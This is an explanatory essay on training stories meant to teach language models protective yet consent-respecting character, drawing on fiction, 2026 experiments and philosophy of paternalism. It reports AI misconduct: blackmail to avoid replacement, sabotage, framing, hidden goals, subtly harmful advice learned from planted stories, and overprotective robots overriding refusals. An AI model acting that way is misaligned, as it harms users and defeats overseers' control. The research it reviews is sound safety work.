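# Writing training stories in which protective AI characters seek consent and stay proportionate

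## What training stories are, and why protective characters are hard to write

A training story is fiction that a person or a model writes so that a developer can include it in a language model's training text. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn by predicting text, and much of that text is about people and machines behaving well or badly. Some developers now think they can improve a model's conduct by adding fiction about AIs that behave well. An obvious main character for such fiction is the protective AI character, whose role or wish is to keep people from harm. Science fiction writers have written about the problems such characters cause since the 1940s.

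Training stories have no fixed format. The stories in *Story Imprinting* (2026), an experiment in which AI assistants took on traits of human characters they resemble, average 500 to 1,000 words and have hardly any plot. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, includes 5,219 texts of public-domain fiction with well-behaved AIs written into them, about 881 million tokens in total (a token is a word or a piece of one). They average nearly 170,000 tokens each, the length of a long novel.

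### Where a story can enter training

Developers train a language model in stages. The longest is pretraining, which uses a vast amount of general text, such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The procedure minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the tokens xₜ. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no fixed character.

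Predicting text about people requires some model of people. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the passage sensibly, a base model must keep track of what each of them knows and wants. The paper, by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses the word persona for a character that a model learns to simulate in this way.

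Fiction seems to supply a lot of this. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, one trained with novels and one without. On novels that neither version had seen, the passages where training on fiction helped most were largely about characters and their relationships with one another. BERT, which fills in missing words, is older and much smaller than current chatbots, so this result is only suggestive. Still, it fits the idea that a story about an AI and the person it looks after could teach a model something about their relationship as well as about the AI.

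The next stage is midtraining, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with more specialised data and some general text. Developers mostly use midtraining to strengthen skills. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents, so using fiction to shape an AI's character at this stage is new.

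The last stage is post-training, which teaches the model to behave as the developer wants. The text now consists of dialogues between a user and "the Assistant", the persona that users of a chat model normally meet. The developer reinforces the Assistant's good replies and discourages its bad ones.

The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models with public training data, gives up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion for extending the length of text the model can handle. Post-training used about 45 billion, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Midtraining was therefore less than 2% of the size of pretraining, but this varies widely between models. SmolLM3 used 3.2 trillion tokens for midtraining and 8 trillion for pretraining, a ratio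 of 40%.

A story fits most naturally into pretraining or midtraining, where it is another document and the model learns to predict all of it, including the narration, the human's lines and the AI's lines. It fits less well into post-training, where the model learns from the Assistant's own replies. Developers can also train an existing model further on documents written by another model, a technique called synthetic document fine-tuning. These documents can be stories, invented news reports, essays or manuals. Anthropic combines this technique with two more common methods, fine-tuning on demonstrations of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

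Developers add documents to training because demonstrations of the right behaviour don't always carry over to new situations. Anthropic points to models that resorted to blackmail or leaked company information in scenarios unlike those in their alignment training. Documents can describe what sort of thing the Assistant is. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training text had demonstrated this. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models hold facts implanted this way and found that the method often, but not always, produces genuine belief.

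### The persona selection model

The theory behind much of the interest in training stories is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026. They claim no originality for the idea, only for naming it and collecting the evidence. It has two parts:

1. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate a great many personas, based on real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AIs.
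2. Post-training refines one of these, the Assistant, and it is mainly this persona that users deal with.

This predicts that training on an input x paired with a reply y will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. In the best-known case, researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and the models went on to express a wish to harm humans. On this account, someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is probably malicious, and the model learned the malice along with the code. The same training did not have that broad effect when the request explicitly asked for insecure code, since a person who writes it on request is doing as asked. Marks and colleagues liken this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

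Fictional AIs matter because the Assistant learns early in post-training that it is an AI, and so draws on whatever the model has read about AIs. There is some direct evidence of this. An experimenter started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about keeping a secret goal hidden, and the model finished the sentence with "making paperclips". Nothing in Claude's post-training plausibly encourages an interest in paperclips, but they are the stock example in writing about AI takeover.

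Marks and colleagues therefore recommend that developers generate stories of AIs behaving admirably and either mix them into the pretraining text or train on them in a separate midtraining phase, as Anthropic has already done. They think this matters most for traits that existing fiction seldom depicts, such as being comfortable with being switched off or modified. A protector's willingness to accept a refusal and still care may well be another such trait.

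The theory's proponents are unsure how complete it is, and in particular whether a model could have aims that belong to no persona. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, also raises the concern that longer and more intensive post-training could make future models less persona-like, and notes that post-training already grew substantially during 2025. The theory gives a reason to expect stories to work, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

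### Dearnaley's proposal

The idea of commissioning such fiction is older than the persona selection model. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, set it out in January 2024, arguing that language models learn their motives from human text and that even kind humans are never as selfless as a very powerful AI would need to be. No such AI exists yet, so the role models have to be fictional. Dearnaley called for a large body of stories by many authors, and in October 2025 a project named Hyperstition AI received a $5,000 grant to start producing some.

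The proposal came with nine criteria. The AI character is not human and never rebels or malfunctions. It is more capable, wiser and more moral than nearly anyone around it. It is utterly selfless, nobody can manipulate it emotionally, and if the story introduces it as honest, it stays honest. If it has powerful enemies, they are never AIs gone bad, because that would set the wrong example. Dearnaley considered duty, honour and romantic love as the character's motive before settling mainly on the love of a doting but clear-eyed grandparent, extended to everybody.

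None of the nine criteria covers what the character should do when someone it loves refuses its help. If anything, they encourage overriding the person, since a character who loves like a grandparent and is hardly ever wrong has every reason to think it knows best. Someone who needs a brain scan may still wish to be left alone, and that case has to be distinguished from one where needs and wishes agree. Writers are told to introduce the character as "aligned to" the "needs/values/wishes" of its people, which obscures this difference by treating the three as interchangeable.

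Later appeals have been larger in scale but no more specific. In September 2026, one writer urged the leading AI companies to generate millions of stories and other documents about AIs "helping, protecting, and loving humans", but did not say what limits that protection should have. The same month, Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) suggested that people might need to write more hopeful science fiction to feed to chatbots.

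### Robots that protect too much

Isaac Asimov had tried something similar for human readers. Tired of plots in which robots destroy their makers, he wrote about robots with built-in safeguards. In the story "Runaround" (1942), he stated these safeguards as the Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second.

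The clause about inaction makes an Asimov robot a protector. Because the laws are ranked, it also means that a person cannot decline protection. "Leave me alone" is an order, and the robot must disobey it if it foresees that obeying would allow harm. Whether the robot can override someone therefore depends largely on what counts as harm, and as Nautilus points out, there is no universal definition.

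Asimov built a story on this problem. In "Little Lost Robot", which appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1947, people at a research station work near low levels of radiation that they can safely stand for a while. The robots keep rushing in to rescue them, and the radiation destroys the robots. So the manufacturer supplies some robots with a shortened First Law, which forbids injuring people but not letting them come to harm. This stops the needless rescues. But Asimov's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, notices that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall on him, because the shortened law allows inaction.

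Four months later the same magazine, Astounding Science Fiction (1947), printed Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands". Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town, finds that a new competitor has opened, offering sleek black machines called humanoids. Their motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They are courteous and tireless and want nothing for themselves. When Underhill runs a red light, one of them stops him and, instead of fining him, explains that driving is too dangerous for humans and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. When he says he would rather take care of himself, another tells him this is no longer necessary.

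The humanoids ask for consent, in a way. One brings Underhill a form assigning all his property to its makers and calls it a legal formality. When he objects, it tells him that he has no choice. By the end the humanoids watch over everything people do, forbid whatever might endanger them, and operate on the brains of those who resist. Sledge, the inventor who built them after a war destroyed his planet, comes back from surgery with no memory of his past life and says he is happy. Underhill sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

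Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, reads Williamson as answering Asimov by looking at his benevolent robots from a different angle, instead of going back to the hostile robots of older fiction. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* traces both writers' robots to the same basic rules. In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson gave two sources for the story. One was the atomic bomb, and the feeling that people could build something with the best intentions and get a disaster. The other, which he recognised only much later, was his early childhood on a remote ranch in Mexico, where he felt "over protected by people whom I couldn't hate because I loved them".

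That second source should worry anyone who hopes to solve the problem by making the AI more loving. The humanoids meet most of Dearnaley's criteria. They are not human, they never break down, they outperform everyone, nobody can flatter or bribe them, and they have no selfish aims. Dearnaley could fairly reply that they fail the criterion on morality, since a wise and good character would not cut into people's brains. But then ruling out characters like the humanoids depends almost entirely on that one criterion, and a writer producing a thousand stories still has to know what a wise and good protector does when the person says no.

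### Overreach and neglect

A protective character can fail through overreach or neglect. Overreach is protection that goes beyond what the person's consent or the size of the danger allows, as with the humanoids. Neglect is failing to give someone help that one owes them and could provide. Calvin's imagined robot, which lets the weight fall, is an extreme case, made worse because the robot created the danger.

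A character can override someone and abandon them in the same incident, so good protection isn't quite a midpoint between the two. An AI does both if it calls an ambulance over someone's objections and then considers the matter closed.

But correcting one does tend to bring on the other, and "Little Lost Robot" shows why in the simplest form. The clause that caused the unwanted rescues also required the wanted ones, so deleting it removed both. Similarly, if a writer fixes an overbearing character by cutting the forced rescue, the scene is left with an AI that watches someone in danger and does nothing.

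Restraint and indifference look alike on the page because both consist of not acting. An AI that says "I understand, it's your decision" might respect the woman it is talking to, or it might have stopped caring what happens to her, and the text supports either reading unless the writer adds something more. If the persona selection model is roughly right, this ambiguity matters for training as well as style, because a model that learns to predict a scene also picks up what sort of character would behave that way. An editor who notices the coldness will probably want the AI to do more, and the quickest fix is to put the forced rescue back.

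### The fall case

In an invented test case, a woman of 74 lives alone and takes a blood thinner. Her home has an AI that can speak, phone people, unlock the door and call an ambulance. She falls and hits her head. She seems lucid and refuses to go to hospital.

Some details favor intervening, and others favor respecting her refusal. A blood thinner makes bleeding inside the skull more dangerous, and a person with such a bleed can seem well at first. Because she lives alone, nobody but the AI is likely to notice if she gets worse. But she is an adult in her own home who appears to know what she is saying, and her refusal would ordinarily settle the matter. The word "seems" leaves some room for doubt, and whether the AI should interfere may depend largely on whether it would only be making sure that her choice is informed, competent and voluntary (soft paternalism) or overriding a choice that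 already meets those conditions (hard paternalism).

A robot under Asimov's full First Law would take her to hospital, because a bleed is a harm and her refusal is only an order, which that law overrides. Under the shortened law, it could leave her where she is, but it could also watch her lose consciousness and do nothing. Williamson's humanoids would probably never have let her live unsupervised.

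"With Folded Hands" contains a similar scene, before the humanoids have taken over. Sledge collapses in the street, and the police want to send him to the city hospital, but he doesn't want to go. Underhill's wife, Aurora, tells them she will take him, drives him to a doctor she knows, and finds the money for his medicine. Aurora can help him because he objects only to the hospital. So far, the woman in the fall case has also refused only the hospital, and the AI has not asked her about anything else.

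## Whether training stories change a model, and what carries over

A writer could continue the fall case by having the AI ask the woman whether it may phone a neighbour or check on her during the night. Adding that scene to training text makes sense only if models learn from such scenes. Experiments from 2026 suggest they do, within limits. Text about well-behaved AIs strongly affects how a model answers questions about similar situations. Researchers disagree about how far the effect spreads, and they have tested stories much less than other kinds of document.

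### Text about well-behaved AIs

The best-controlled evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, a study by the research group Geodesic and its collaborators. They compared language models that differed only in their training data about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The researchers trained one model on ordinary text and another on ordinary text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

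The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated documents about similar situations, with an average of about 2,800 per question in which the AI behaved well. These were news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and plot summaries, and they explained why the AI avoided the other option. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents.

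The base models chose the misaligned option at these rates:

| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is more impressive because the model had seen no documents written for those questions. But the questions still had the same format and covered similar topics, such as deception and power-seeking. When Geodesic posted an early version online, one commenter guessed that much of the effect came from how closely the documents resembled the test. The documents also barely changed the models' scores on a "Big Five" personality test, which suggests a fairly narrow effect. A model could learn from the documents not to deceive its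 developers without learning how to treat a woman who refuses an ambulance.

The effect persisted after all the models went through the same post-training on conversations and preferred answers, which included some safety examples. When the researchers then prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had earlier been trained only on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had also been trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

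Developers may not need to train a model from scratch, either. Without that instruction, the rate after post-training was 35% for the model trained on ordinary text and 13% when the good documents were included throughout pretraining and midtraining. Adding them only in midtraining gave 24%, and adding them in a short extra stage at the end gave 15%. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Geodesic could train each model only once, so small differences between these figures may not mean much.

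### The Hyperstition stories

Most of those documents read like short, dense articles. Geodesic also tested fiction from Hyperstition AI, which had won a grant to produce it. *Silicon Morality Plays*, by Aaron Silverbook, describes the first corpus, the 5,000 rewritten novels. Silverbook borrowed existing plots, such as that of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, because the models that wrote the novels were bad at constructing their own plots and at stopping at the right point.

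Hyperstition then produced about 40,000 short stories of roughly 10,000 words each. Their heroes are benevolent beings who follow principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. The settings range from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. The beings have a made-up name that appears nowhere else in the training text, so researchers could later tell a model that it was one of them and see whether it behaved like them.

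Geodesic added the novels to one model's midtraining and 28,872 of the short stories to another's. Both did far worse on the misalignment questions than the model trained on dense documents. The short stories seemed to help a little. When told it was one of the benevolent beings, the model trained on them chose the misaligned option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. But Geodesic had also filtered most discussion of AI out of the story models' training text. Filtering alone had cut the rate from 45% to 31%, so the stories may have contributed very little.

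There are several possible reasons. Unlike the stories, the dense documents resembled the test questions. Much of the text in a story also describes scenery, plot and other characters. One Geodesic researcher guessed that the short stories contained about a twentieth as much direct description of how the beings should behave as the dense documents did. A model this small may also be unable to apply a lesson from a mild fictional scene to a high-stakes decision. To separate these explanations, someone would have to write stories and articles from the same scenarios and compare them, which Geodesic has suggested but not yet done.

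Hyperstition's team became more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to give a model a character, and proposed trying something as simple and repetitive as television for toddlers. That conclusion may be hasty, because the questions were about AIs deceiving people or seizing power. Nobody checked whether either story model had become more considerate in ordinary conversation, which is what many of the stories were about.

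### Anthropic's stories

Anthropic got better results from fiction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in simulated situations where it has a goal and an unethical way of reaching it. In the best-known one, Claude can avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

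Researchers first trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, then on general chat transcripts. They compared it with a model trained only on the transcripts. The stories reduced misbehaviour significantly, although none of them dealt with blackmail or the other test situations.

For a larger experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, many of them about ordinary but difficult conversations with users. The stories showed what they call good "mental health", including setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in hard conversations. The narration described the AI's thoughts and feelings as well as its actions. Adding these stories to other documents about Claude and its constitution cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the other documents alone. With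 a large mixture of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

It isn't clear which part of the stories caused the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues think the psychological content matters, but they allow that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well. Some of the improvement could also come from simply adding more text, since they found the blackmail rate kept falling as they added more documents about the constitution.

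Their most striking result, from chat transcripts, is that training on refusals reduced misbehaviour much more when the assistant explained its reasons. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines to misbehave, in situations much like the tests, reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When they generated the replies with extra instructions, so that the assistant discussed its values and why it was declining, the rate fell to about 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of transcripts, 3 million tokens, in which the assistant has no dilemma of its own and gives thoughtful advice to a user who does.

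If this applies to stories, a scene in which the AI puts down the phone because the woman said no would teach a model less than one that explains why her answer matters to the AI. Narration can naturally include such explanations, which was part of Anthropic's case for using stories. But Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare stories that give reasons with stories that leave them out.

To check whether the effect lasts, they also trained several versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that had first been trained on documents about the constitution stayed ahead of the one that had not. This later training rewarded much the same conduct as the documents described. OpenAI's later training did not, and that difference may be important.

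### OpenAI's contrary result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a largely negative result with Geodesic's documents. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs, trained another on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then went through the same post-training on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

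On Geodesic's own questions, the three models ranked as expected, with the good-AI model best and the bad-AI model worst. The gaps between them were smaller than in Geodesic's results, and all three scored much better overall. This ranking did not hold on tests less like the documents. OpenAI ran seven chat tests, including tests for deception and for sabotaging human oversight, and the good-AI and bad-AI models scored about the same on five of them. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

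In the other two chat tests, the good-AI model did better on blackmail, while the bad-AI model did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs in areas such as health, education and law. The benchmark matters most for a protective character because its marking criteria include respect for human agency, along with concern for long-term outcomes and prosocial reasoning. OpenAI gives only an overall score, so the bad-AI model may not have been better at respecting people's choices. Still, anyone who expects stories of good AIs to teach respect for a refusal has to account for this result, since the benchmark partly measures that quality.

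Both models also did better than the untouched model on this benchmark and on blackmail. OpenAI hypothesises that documents of either kind may make the topic of AI misconduct more prominent for the model, so that it learns good behaviour more readily from later training. It says it has no good explanation for why the bad documents sometimes did better.

This possibility also applies to Anthropic's result. Kutasov and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on stories about badly behaved AIs, so they can't rule out that almost any stories about AI ethics would have helped.

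### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in almost every respect:

| | *Alignment Pretraining* | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models | About the size of o4-mini |
| Added text | Documents about AIs in specific dilemmas | Documents about Claude's constitution, and stories | A sample of the *Alignment Pretraining* documents |
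| Later training | Conversations, with some safety examples | General chat; in some runs, reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training |
| Tests | Two-option questions | Mainly simulated blackmail, sabotage and framing | Two-option questions, chat and agent tasks |
| Main result | Large improvement | Moderate to large improvement | Improvement mostly limited to similar questions |

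The findings agree on two points and conflict on the rest. OpenAI reproduced Geodesic's result on Geodesic's questions, though more weakly. It also found an advantage for good documents on blackmail, one of Anthropic's main tests.

OpenAI mentions that 340 million tokens may have been too few. That could be part of the explanation, but Anthropic saw an effect from 14 million tokens of stories, so the difference in content seems a likelier cause. Anthropic wrote about Claude's character and the reasons behind its conduct, while Geodesic's documents describe what various AIs did in particular dilemmas.

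Later training probably matters even more. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. The AI can either follow a charter that shares work fairly or hire the cheapest crew. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair choice and the cheapest choice later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

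The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the AI chose the cheapest crew against the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. A developer who asked such a model whether it respected people's refusals could therefore get a perfect answer even if it no longer respected them in practice.

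Replacing worked examples with reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a smaller model, the advantage from reading about the charter dropped from 34% to 8%. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning and then picked the cheap crew anyway. These findings fit OpenAI's result well, since OpenAI's post-training relied on reinforcement learning and did nothing to reinforce the documents. Baines and colleagues' result suggests that documents and stories give a model a tendency that later training can strengthen or wipe out, though the trading world is artificial and they mostly ran each condition once.

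Starting earlier may also help. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections, based on a constitution, into about 10% of the documents that a 3-billion-parameter model read. Models that read the reflections from the start of pretraining made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but models that read them only in midtraining did not. Midtraining was enough to help models resist users' attempts to get harmful answers. The reflections were comments on other texts, not stories, and the benefit shrank unless post-training used the same voice. Still, respect for a refusal seems closer to a value than to a defence against trickery, so midtraining alone may teach it poorly.

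Google's experience suggests that the details are hard to get right. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about the model's good traits. The researchers spent many weeks without positive results before seeing improvement on most of their tests. Early versions of the model could list the traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation.

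### Whether stories about bad AIs do harm

If stories about good AIs improve a model, stories about bad ones might make it worse. Anthropic has publicly blamed Claude's blackmail on internet text that portrays AIs as evil and keen to preserve themselves. The blog post *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* objects that the company's research doesn't show this. Claude might equally have learned blackmail from stories about humans, or learned to seek power during reinforcement learning, and training on many positive stories could have overridden either. A commenter seems right to reply that the success of the positive stories shows that earlier training text affects Claude's behaviour, which makes Anthropic's explanation plausible but unproven.

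*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does. It cites an experiment in which training on documents about Claude cheating on tasks made Claude cheat more, but fairly simple post-training then removed most of the effect.

Geodesic's results on the bad documents are mixed. When it added them late in training, misaligned choices rose to between 67% and 74%, and after post-training they were still about 10 points higher than in the model trained on ordinary text. When it spread them throughout training, the model behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. So bad examples can do harm, but in this study the harm depended heavily on when they were added. The case for adding good text doesn't depend on how much harm bad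 text does.

Good text may also carry a risk. The post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that more capable models will recognise the stories as fabrications and come to distrust the people who wrote them. In the discussion of the post, a defender of the method replied that developers could tell the model that the stories are synthetic. Anthropic's stories were already clearly fictional.

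### What passes from a character to the Assistant

*Story Imprinting* looks more closely at what a model takes from a character. The researchers fine-tuned two finished chat models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, on thousands of short stories about people helping other people, with no AIs in them. They then checked whether the Assistant had acquired the helpers' traits in ordinary conversation.

In one experiment, they gave GPT-4.1 6,000 stories in which a helper gives good advice on everyday matters. In 100 of them, or 1.7%, the other character insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. The test topics, which included medicine and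 home safety, were new to the model, so it had learned something more general than a few bad tips. (Kimi-K2.6 sometimes gave harmful advice even without the sabotage stories, because it dropped its safe advice when a user rejected it.)

A second experiment changed only the narration and kept the dialogue the same. Every helper willingly gave correct advice, both about spreadsheets and to people going through hard times. But in one set of 4,000 stories, the helpers' body language suggested that they disliked spreadsheets. For example, one helper's fingers stop in the middle of a keystroke when the subject comes up. The researchers removed any story that stated the preference outright. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after stories with neutral narration and 66% after stories that hinted at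 a liking for spreadsheets. The preference also spread to tasks that the stories never mentioned, such as logic puzzles.

A third set of experiments tested which characters' traits the Assistant adopts. The researchers mixed stories about helpful characters, who start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, with stories about dismissive characters, who talk about crows. They also ran the experiment with bees and crows swapped. The Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When the researchers told the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed, so it had learned both habits and linked each to a type of person. When polite people asking for help replaced the dismissive characters, the gap was smaller, about 30% to 20%.

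These experiments used an unusual format in which the Assistant writes the stories at a user's request. In the third experiment, training a base model directly on the stories gave broadly similar results. Nobody has repeated the first two experiments in a full midtraining run, where a few thousand short stories would be a tiny part of the text and later training could undo their effect.

### A protector who resents a refusal

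A protective AI character is helpful, polite and knowledgeable, and is usually the one giving advice. Because it closely resembles the Assistant, its faults should carry over to the model more readily than those of a rude paramedic in the same story.

Suppose the woman in the fall case refuses to go to hospital, and the AI answers, "All right. I won't call them." The narrator adds that its voice has gone flat, and that it turns off the hall light a little sooner than usual. An editor who checks only what the AI says and whether it does as she asked would approve the scene, but in the spreadsheet experiment a model learned an attitude from this kind of detail.

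We can only guess what the model would learn here, because spreadsheets are so different from head injuries. It might come to prefer users who take its advice. It might also respond to a refusal as the sabotaging helpers responded to an insult, by helping less well from then on. The Assistant would then stay polite but neglect a user who had turned down one suggestion, giving them shorter answers and fewer warnings. Judging by the 100 sabotage stories, a small number of such scenes could be enough to cause this. Writers can also easily include them by accident, because hurt feelings are a common way to show that a character cares.

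Removing all feeling from the narration would bring back the problem of indifference. It is probably better to direct the AI's worry at the risks she faces. The narrator can say that it is thinking about the blood thinner and the hours she will spend alone, and that it is relieved when she agrees to a call in the morning. This shows concern for her without any grievance about her answer. Kutasov and colleagues did something similar when they narrated an AI's inner calm in difficult conversations, although they didn't test that element separately.

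The story should also dramatize the moment. Baines and colleagues found that models followed a rule less well when the documents only described AIs as following it, without examples of them applying it. So a narrator saying that the AI "always respected her wishes" will probably teach less than a scene in which she says no and the AI stops.

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on stories about consent, restraint or accepting a refusal. The closest result is an accidental one from Google DeepMind. The researchers wanted Gemini to show "appropriate agency", so they trained it on chat examples in which the assistant asks for clarification when a request is unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned from them to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The team's explanation is that if nearly all the examples have the form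 "if X, then Y", a model can learn to do Y regardless of X.

The team found a similar problem in its documents, where a character would often criticise Gemini and then realise that Gemini had been right. The researchers thought this sent a confusing signal and began screening it out. A story in which the woman later admits that she should have listened follows the same pattern.

A collection in which the AI always asks first and accepts the answer could go wrong in the same way as the clarification examples. A model trained on it might ask the woman's permission to call an ambulance after she has stopped responding. Some stories would need to show her unable to answer, and others to show everyday help that doesn't require asking.

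## Consent: when a person's yes or no should settle the matter

Writers need a principle for deciding when the AI in a story should wait for an answer and when it should act without one. In the fall case, the woman has said no. Philosophers have argued for over 160 years about when a refusal like hers should be final, and much of the argument goes back to an example about a bridge.

### Mill's bridge

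In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge that others know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, anyone nearby may seize him and turn him back. Mill didn't count this as a real infringement of the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

Mill's answer changes when harm is possible but not certain. Only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and then let him go. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

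A bleed inside the skull is a danger and not a certainty, so on Mill's view the AI should warn the woman and leave the decision to her, unless the blow to her head has made her delirious. In The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, C. L. Ten reads Mill as allowing the bystander to restrain the man only temporarily, and only because the man doesn't know the bridge is unsafe and there is no time to tell him. An AI that can speak to the woman at any moment nearly always has time to warn her before it does anything else.

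Philosophers now use the bridge to separate soft paternalism, which only makes sure that a choice is informed, competent and voluntary, from hard paternalism, which overrides the choice even when it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives a version in which the walker speaks only Japanese and the bystander can't explain the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the bridge. If he knows and still wants to cross, even if he wants to die, the soft paternalist has to let him, while a hard paternalist would sometimes still stop him.

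### The argument for going no further than soft paternalism

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended this limit at length in *Harm to Self* (1986). Feinberg was mainly concerned with criminal law, but the underlying idea, that each person is sovereign over their own life, applies to private conduct too. Drawing on the account by Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, one can set out the argument like this:

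1. Where nobody else's interests are at stake, each person has the right to decide what happens in their own life.
2. The right protects a choice if it is voluntary enough, which means roughly that the person knows the relevant facts, can think clearly and isn't acting under pressure.
3. A choice that falls short of this isn't really the person's own, so preventing it doesn't violate the right.
4. If nobody can tell whether a choice is voluntary enough, others may interfere briefly to find out.
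5. No amount of good to the person can justify violating the right.
6. So others may interfere with someone for their own good only to find out or ensure that the choice is voluntary enough, and then they must accept it.

Most of the dispute is about whether a person's good can ever outweigh the right. Arneson argues that it can, because violations of a right can be large or tiny. Stealing someone's spare shirt button violates their property rights but hardly matters. A seat-belt law restricts people far less than a law dictating their religion. Arneson calls refusing to interfere "fanaticism" when the interference is slight and the harm it prevents is enormous.

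Arneson's argument seems right about very small intrusions. If the AI left the hall light on after the woman had told it not to, few people would call that a serious wrong. But the argument is much weaker in the case of sending her to hospital by force, because strangers would have to come into her home and hold her down.

Conly makes a broader attack in *Against Autonomy*. She argues that we value autonomy because we think people reason well about how to reach their goals, and that psychologists have shown they often don't. For example, smokers typically wish they had never started, and education and high prices haven't stopped people from starting. She concludes that an intervention should be judged only by whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including psychological harm to the people it restricts.

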